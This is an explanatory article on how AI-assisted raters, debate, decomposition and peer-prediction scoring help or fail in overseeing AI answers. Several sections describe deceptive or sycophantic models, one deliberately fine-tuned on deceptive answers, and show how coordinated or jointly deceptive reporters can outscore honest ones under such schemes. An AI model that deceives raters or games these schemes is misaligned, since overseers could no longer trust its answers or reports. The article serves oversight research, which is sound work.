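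Six doctors from a Rwandan district hospital rated the answers on 11 criteria, from medical accuracy to understanding of the local context. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five AI judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scores. The researchers considered an AI judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

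The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. The best weighted combination of AI judges matched the doctors on only five.

All the AI judges failed on demographic bias, which covers unfair assumptions about age, sex, ethnicity or wealth. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the doctors found bias in some. If a developer trained a model on such ratings, this criterion would have no effect, because a score that is the same for every answer doesn't favor one answer over another. Averaging the scores of several AI judges wouldn't help if they all give perfect scores.

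Other standards would shift as well. An answer one standard deviation longer had 1.2 times the odds of a higher score from the doctors, 2.6 times from Claude and 3.4 times from Gemini. A policy trained on either AI judge's scores would be rewarded more for long answers than one trained on the doctors' scores.

The doctors tended to favour answers written by people, perhaps from prejudice or because those answers fitted local practice better. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody had established the correct ratings, so an AI judge that disagreed with the doctors could sometimes have been right. They used a simple prompt and suggest that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines might reduce the disagreement. Some of what the doctors knew may therefore be easy to write down.

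Developers may accept the loss because Claude's evaluations cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with about $9.17 for a doctor's. The AI judges agreed with the doctors less than the doctors agreed among themselves. The AI judges agreed with one another more than the doctors did, but that may not mean they were reliable.

Keeping the doctors and giving them an AI assistant wouldn't automatically solve the problem. An assistant that doesn't detect demographic bias wouldn't flag it, and a busy doctor might take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. The Rwandan doctors worked without AI help, so the study can't show whether they would still have noticed the bias with it.

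### Critiques that point to errors

The simplest help is a critique, in which a model lists possible faults for the rater to check. An early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including summaries written to mislead them.

OpenAI later tried this with the kind of contractors who supplied its training data. It trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and that OpenAI was starting to build such help into its RLHF rating process.

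The accompanying paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reports that CriticGPT alone caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. Contractors who had its help wrote more complete critiques than those who didn't, but no more complete than the model's own. They could still recognise many of the model's false alarms, so their critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than the model's did.

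AI critiques can also be incomplete. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. A rater who relies on such a critique may miss a problem that it omits.

More recent experiments show that help can raise confidence without improving judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, is a particular danger here. In one study, people could research GPT-4's answers online, and some also had guidance from GPT-4 itself. People with and without this guidance became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

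In another study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can produce a good team score without anyone learning to spot the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models come to know nearly everything the person knows.

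Better presentation may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of what an AI agent had done on the web, including its assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

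### Debate between two models

A single critic may argue for a mistake, and the rater hears only one side. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model can win by exposing the other's errors. If one defends a recipe with the wrong oven temperature, the other can point to the step with the error, so the rater needs to check only that step. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

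Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also misjudge a claim about US policy towards them. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments.

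| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, right half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person deciding alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the group with one adviser, so it had more room to improve. When people in another group discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining separate judgements worked better, although the researchers calculated the votes from existing answers instead of asking real juries to vote.

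Carro and colleagues tested whether people had learned something general by asking some participants about a related claim that the debate had not covered. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which could be due to chance. A rater may therefore correct one judgement without being able to apply the same knowledge to a related question.

Earlier results were mixed. Carro and colleagues describe experiments in which short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when an adviser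 contradicted people with mainstream beliefs.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate can help a judge only if the judge can tell which argument is better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which debate was the most successful form of oversight at a given gap in ability, but every form became less successful as the gap grew.

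### Splitting a judgement into parts

Raters can also check one part of an answer instead of judging it all at once. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that an AI model claims has no conflicts. The organiser may not have time to check everything but can ask whether one speaker can attend both her sessions. If one runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can see that the claim is false without any skill in planning conferences.

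Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some parts of a difficult task remain matters of judgement even after the task is split up. They discuss how people might check AI-written research on whether a new model is safe. Someone would still have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree. Splitting the task helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

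The teaching videos support this point. Dong and colleagues had split quality into ten dimensions, yet the experts agreed only moderately when they worked alone. A rater can look up when a cell copies its DNA, but still needs experience with seventh-graders to judge whether an explanation moves too fast for them.

Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would, even if a reviewer finds no other fault in any of them. People can also misjudge single parts. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

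### How many checks are enough

If a claim passes one small check, it may still be false. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks a person should make, given two ways in which a check can go wrong. A false claim may pass a check that the person carries out correctly, with probability at most $q$. The person may also make a mistake, so let $c$ be the lowest probability that they carry out the check correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only if the check exposes it and the person makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

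$$1-c(1-q)$$

In one of their examples, $q$ is 20% and $c$ starts at 98.5%, then falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check as the person tires. The first check therefore lets a false claim through with probability at most $1-0.985\times 0.8$, or 21.2%. The limit for the second check is 21.3%, and multiplying the two gives 4.5%.

But each added check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI always supplies the information needed, a true claim passes two checks with a probability of at least $0.985\times 0.984$, or 96.9%. Suppose the person wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

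| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most | Both targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | Almost 0% | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | Almost 0% | 22.0% | No |

Any number from 2 to 11 meets both targets. The calculation applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes judgements such as whether a video's pace is right. The 98.5% is an assumption, because the researchers' simulations used AI models in place of people.

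The 20% is optimistic for many tasks. Suppose a schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one. Checking one requirement at random finds the conflict only 2% of the time, so $q$ is 98%. Even a person who never made mistakes would need 114 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule below 10%, and could check all 50 requirements instead.

Repeated checks also protect against false claims only if the limit on the chance of accepting one in each check holds regardless of what happened in earlier checks. If a rater wrongly believes that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, the chance of accepting the narrator's statement stays close to 100%, however many times the rater checks it without opening a biology textbook.

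## Asking raters what others will answer

All 12 experts accepted the false statement about meiosis, so no way of counting their votes could have corrected it. In other cases, a few raters notice a mistake that the rest miss, but they are outvoted. Asking raters to predict other people's answers can sometimes recover what those few know.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Each person also predicted what percentage of the others would say yes. The researchers then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

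Suppose 65% of people say "yes", but people expect 75% to say it. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, more than the expected 25%, so the method chooses "no", which is correct.

The method works because informed people can often foresee the common mistake. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can guess why others would choose Philadelphia, so they expect to be in the minority. Someone who has never heard of Harrisburg has little reason to expect many people to say no. If the first group predicts 66% for yes and the second 80%, the average prediction is about 75%, well above the actual 65%.

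Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. In a world where Philadelphia was the capital, 90% of people might say yes, compared with 60% in the real one. People aren't sure which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The real share is 60%, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace the prediction. The researchers prove this with two idealised questions, the second about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The votes and the confidence are identical, and only the predictions differ:

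| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those saying yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those saying no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In RLHF, developers might also ask raters what percentage of raters will choose recipe A. A rater who spots the wrong oven temperature could predict that most people will overlook it. But the method assumes that one answer is right. If raters disagree because they want different things, a surprisingly popular answer may just reflect a taste that is more common than raters predicted.

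### Capitals, skin lesions and works of art

Across 490 yes-or-no judgements, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. Three groups judged statements about the 50 US state capitals, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and other groups answered general knowledge questions or estimated the prices of artworks.

Errors fell most for the state capitals, by 48%. Those statements suited the method because each one named a state's largest city as its capital, and people can easily foresee that others will mistake the largest city for the capital. For general knowledge, errors fell by only 14%. The average predictions were mostly between 40% and 60%, and when people expect an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority answer.

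The artworks show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The method corrected this by classifying a work as expensive when at least about 25% of people thought it was.

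Raters who compare long chatbot answers may be more like the general knowledge group. They would need to know which mistakes other raters miss, and someone who has just found an error may not know how hard it was to find.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Prelec and colleagues could assume that people answered honestly. But a paid rater may prefer to guess and move on, and the developer often can't check the answer. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to give raters a reason to answer honestly in this situation.

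The simplest rule pays raters for agreeing, which encourages them to hide what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture they are labelling. If payment depends on matching someone else's label, that person does better to write just "lynx".

The original form of peer prediction, from 2005, pays for information about other reports instead:

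1. A rater reports whether an answer contains a serious error.
2. The developer calculates how likely a second rater is to report an error, given what the first one reported.
3. The first rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that this calculation gave to the second rater's actual report.

Suppose a second rater finds an error 40% of the time when the first has found one, and 10% of the time when the first has found none. A rater who has found an error scores −0.67 on average for reporting it and −0.98 for denying it. If raters were paid for agreeing, denying the error would be the better choice, because the second rater will probably miss it. But the developer must know both percentages in advance, which Lehmann considers unlikely in most real applications.

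*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) avoids this requirement for comparisons like those in RLHF. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B. A second rater compares a third answer, C, with B, and another compares C with A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The first rater therefore gains 2 points if the others prefer C to B and A to C, loses 2 points if they prefer B to C and C to A, and otherwise gets nothing. Someone who always picks the answer on the left earns zero on average. The paper tests the rule on existing data about which sushi people prefer, so nobody in the test was answering for these payments.

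In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) later proved that even paying raters for agreement can make it worthwhile for them to rank honestly. The proof assumes that each honest comparison is more likely to match another rater's than to contradict it, whatever else the rater knows. That assumption would not hold for the recipe with the wrong oven temperature, because a rater who spots the mistake expects others to disagree.

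### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec had proposed a more ambitious rule in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. It combines payment with the question about other people's answers, so the developer doesn't need to know any probabilities beforehand. A person who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is the share that this person predicted, and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

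In the Philadelphia example, the geometric means of the predictions are about 74.8% for yes and 24.1% for no. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are:

| Answer | Share of people | Their prediction for yes | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 80% | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| No | 35% | 66% | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

People can't calculate these scores before they answer, but answering honestly is still their best guess at how to score well. Anyone who believes an answer can treat that belief as slight evidence that others share it, so they should expect the answer to be more common than people who disagree with it predict.

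The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that there are many respondents, who start from the same background beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. It also assumes that each respondent wants the highest average score and expects the others to be honest. Under these assumptions, nobody can gain by being the only one to change their report, which game theorists call a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

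Real payment schemes may violate even the assumption about average scores. If only the top tenth of raters receive a bonus, a rater could benefit from making a risky report with a lower average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that such non-linear payments are common in practice, and that no earlier rule guaranteed honesty under them without strong assumptions.

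There is also little evidence from people. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such rules and concluded that it was too early to recommend them for science, policy or business. In a 2014 experiment, paid participants played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People who received a fixed payment were more truthful. The game made cheating easy because it showed players what each combination of reports would earn. Honest reporting also took no effort, so the payments could not help by encouraging people to work harder.

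In most experiments with the truth serum, researchers did not explain the scoring formula. They told people that honest answers would earn the most, and this often helped. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. When they were also told that honest answers would earn the most, they said 47%, close to the 44% given by those who had to hand over the money. Lehmann attributes such results to the promise rather than the scoring rule, and warns that the promise may be untrue if other people answer dishonestly.

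### Small models that score larger ones

Language models can calculate probabilities that people would find hard to state, which makes peer prediction easier to apply to them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to score models' written answers without knowing which were correct. Three roles are involved:

- The source is the model whose answer receives the score.
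- The target is another model that has answered the same question.
- The expert is a model that predicts the target's answer. Despite the name, it can be much weaker than the other two.

If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the answers of the source and the target, the source earns

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the expert assigns. If reading the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's, the source earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it halves the probability, the source loses as much. The models take turns in the roles of source and target, and each one's scores are combined. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps to predict even wrong ones, because someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip.

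For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected new answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth the size of each copy. DPO training on 120,000 pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

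The researchers also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. An AI judge that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when the judged models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also held for the reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, whose arguments had misled hurried raters.

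Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, while a weak one depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage. But that doesn't fully explain what happened with larger experts. In another test, the researchers measured how well the scores tracked whether each answer was correct, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none:

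| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

If a juror needs no witness, the scores should be uninformative, but with the largest expert they slightly favoured wrong answers. All the correlations are low, partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong grade. When the researchers compared average scores with average accuracy in each subject area, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out whether the method works with a given expert on a given subject.

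### The truth serum as a reward against sycophancy

In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the Bayesian truth serum itself as a reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They gave a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sampled 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored the responses as if each came from a separate respondent, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

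Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If 40% of responses agree with the user but predictions average about 50%, agreeing is less common than predicted, and its answer score is about −0.22. Disagreeing scores about 0.18, so training favours disagreeing.

For the small model SmolLM3-3B, the share of questions on which the user's opinion changed the answer fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. These results come from one training run and 100 test questions. On the same test, three of four other models hardly changed. The fourth improved, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which saved version to test, because later in training the model began to give the same answer whether or not the user expressed an opinion.

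The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as using the full score, which the theory doesn't explain. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers worked about as well and used about an eightieth of the computing power. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore recommend their method when correct answers are scarce. They also warn that the method pushes a model towards what it already believes, so a model would keep its false beliefs.

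Both experiments collected reports from models, not people. The experiments on capitals and artworks support the inference that the same scores would improve human ratings in RLHF, but the training results do not. A rater has to think about what others will say, whereas a language model's probabilities are available with no extra effort. Developers would also need several raters for each pair of answers, and they often pay for only one.

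### Shared errors, coordination and empty answers

Asking raters to predict others' answers can't help when no rater has the missing knowledge. Suppose 100 raters judge the false statement that cells copy their DNA in prophase I. If 97 accept it and the raters predicted, on average, that 95% would, then accepting it is surprisingly popular, and the method confirms the false answer.

AI models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a better way of combining the answers could in principle have found nearly all the correct ones. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that when every model gives the same wrong answer, no measure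 of agreement can reveal the mistake.

Coordination is a different problem, because raters may have the knowledge and not report it. Suppose they agree to call every statement correct and to predict that 100% of raters will do so. Under the truth serum, each of them scores zero. With $\alpha=1$, the scores of an honest group also add up to zero, so honest raters score no higher on average than those who never watched the video. A smaller $\alpha$ would give the honest group a higher average. But for yes-or-no questions, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe would still score as high as the honest group.

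A similar failure occurred in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues without any coordination between the models. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In the training experiment, three of the four had been honest.

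Evidence from outside the group can expose some shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers to each medical question. The eight often agreed, and on three standard tests between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asked again. The majority answer changed in only 3.3–5.5% of the cases where it had been right and in 14.0–26.5% of those where it had been wrong, so most of the shared errors remained.
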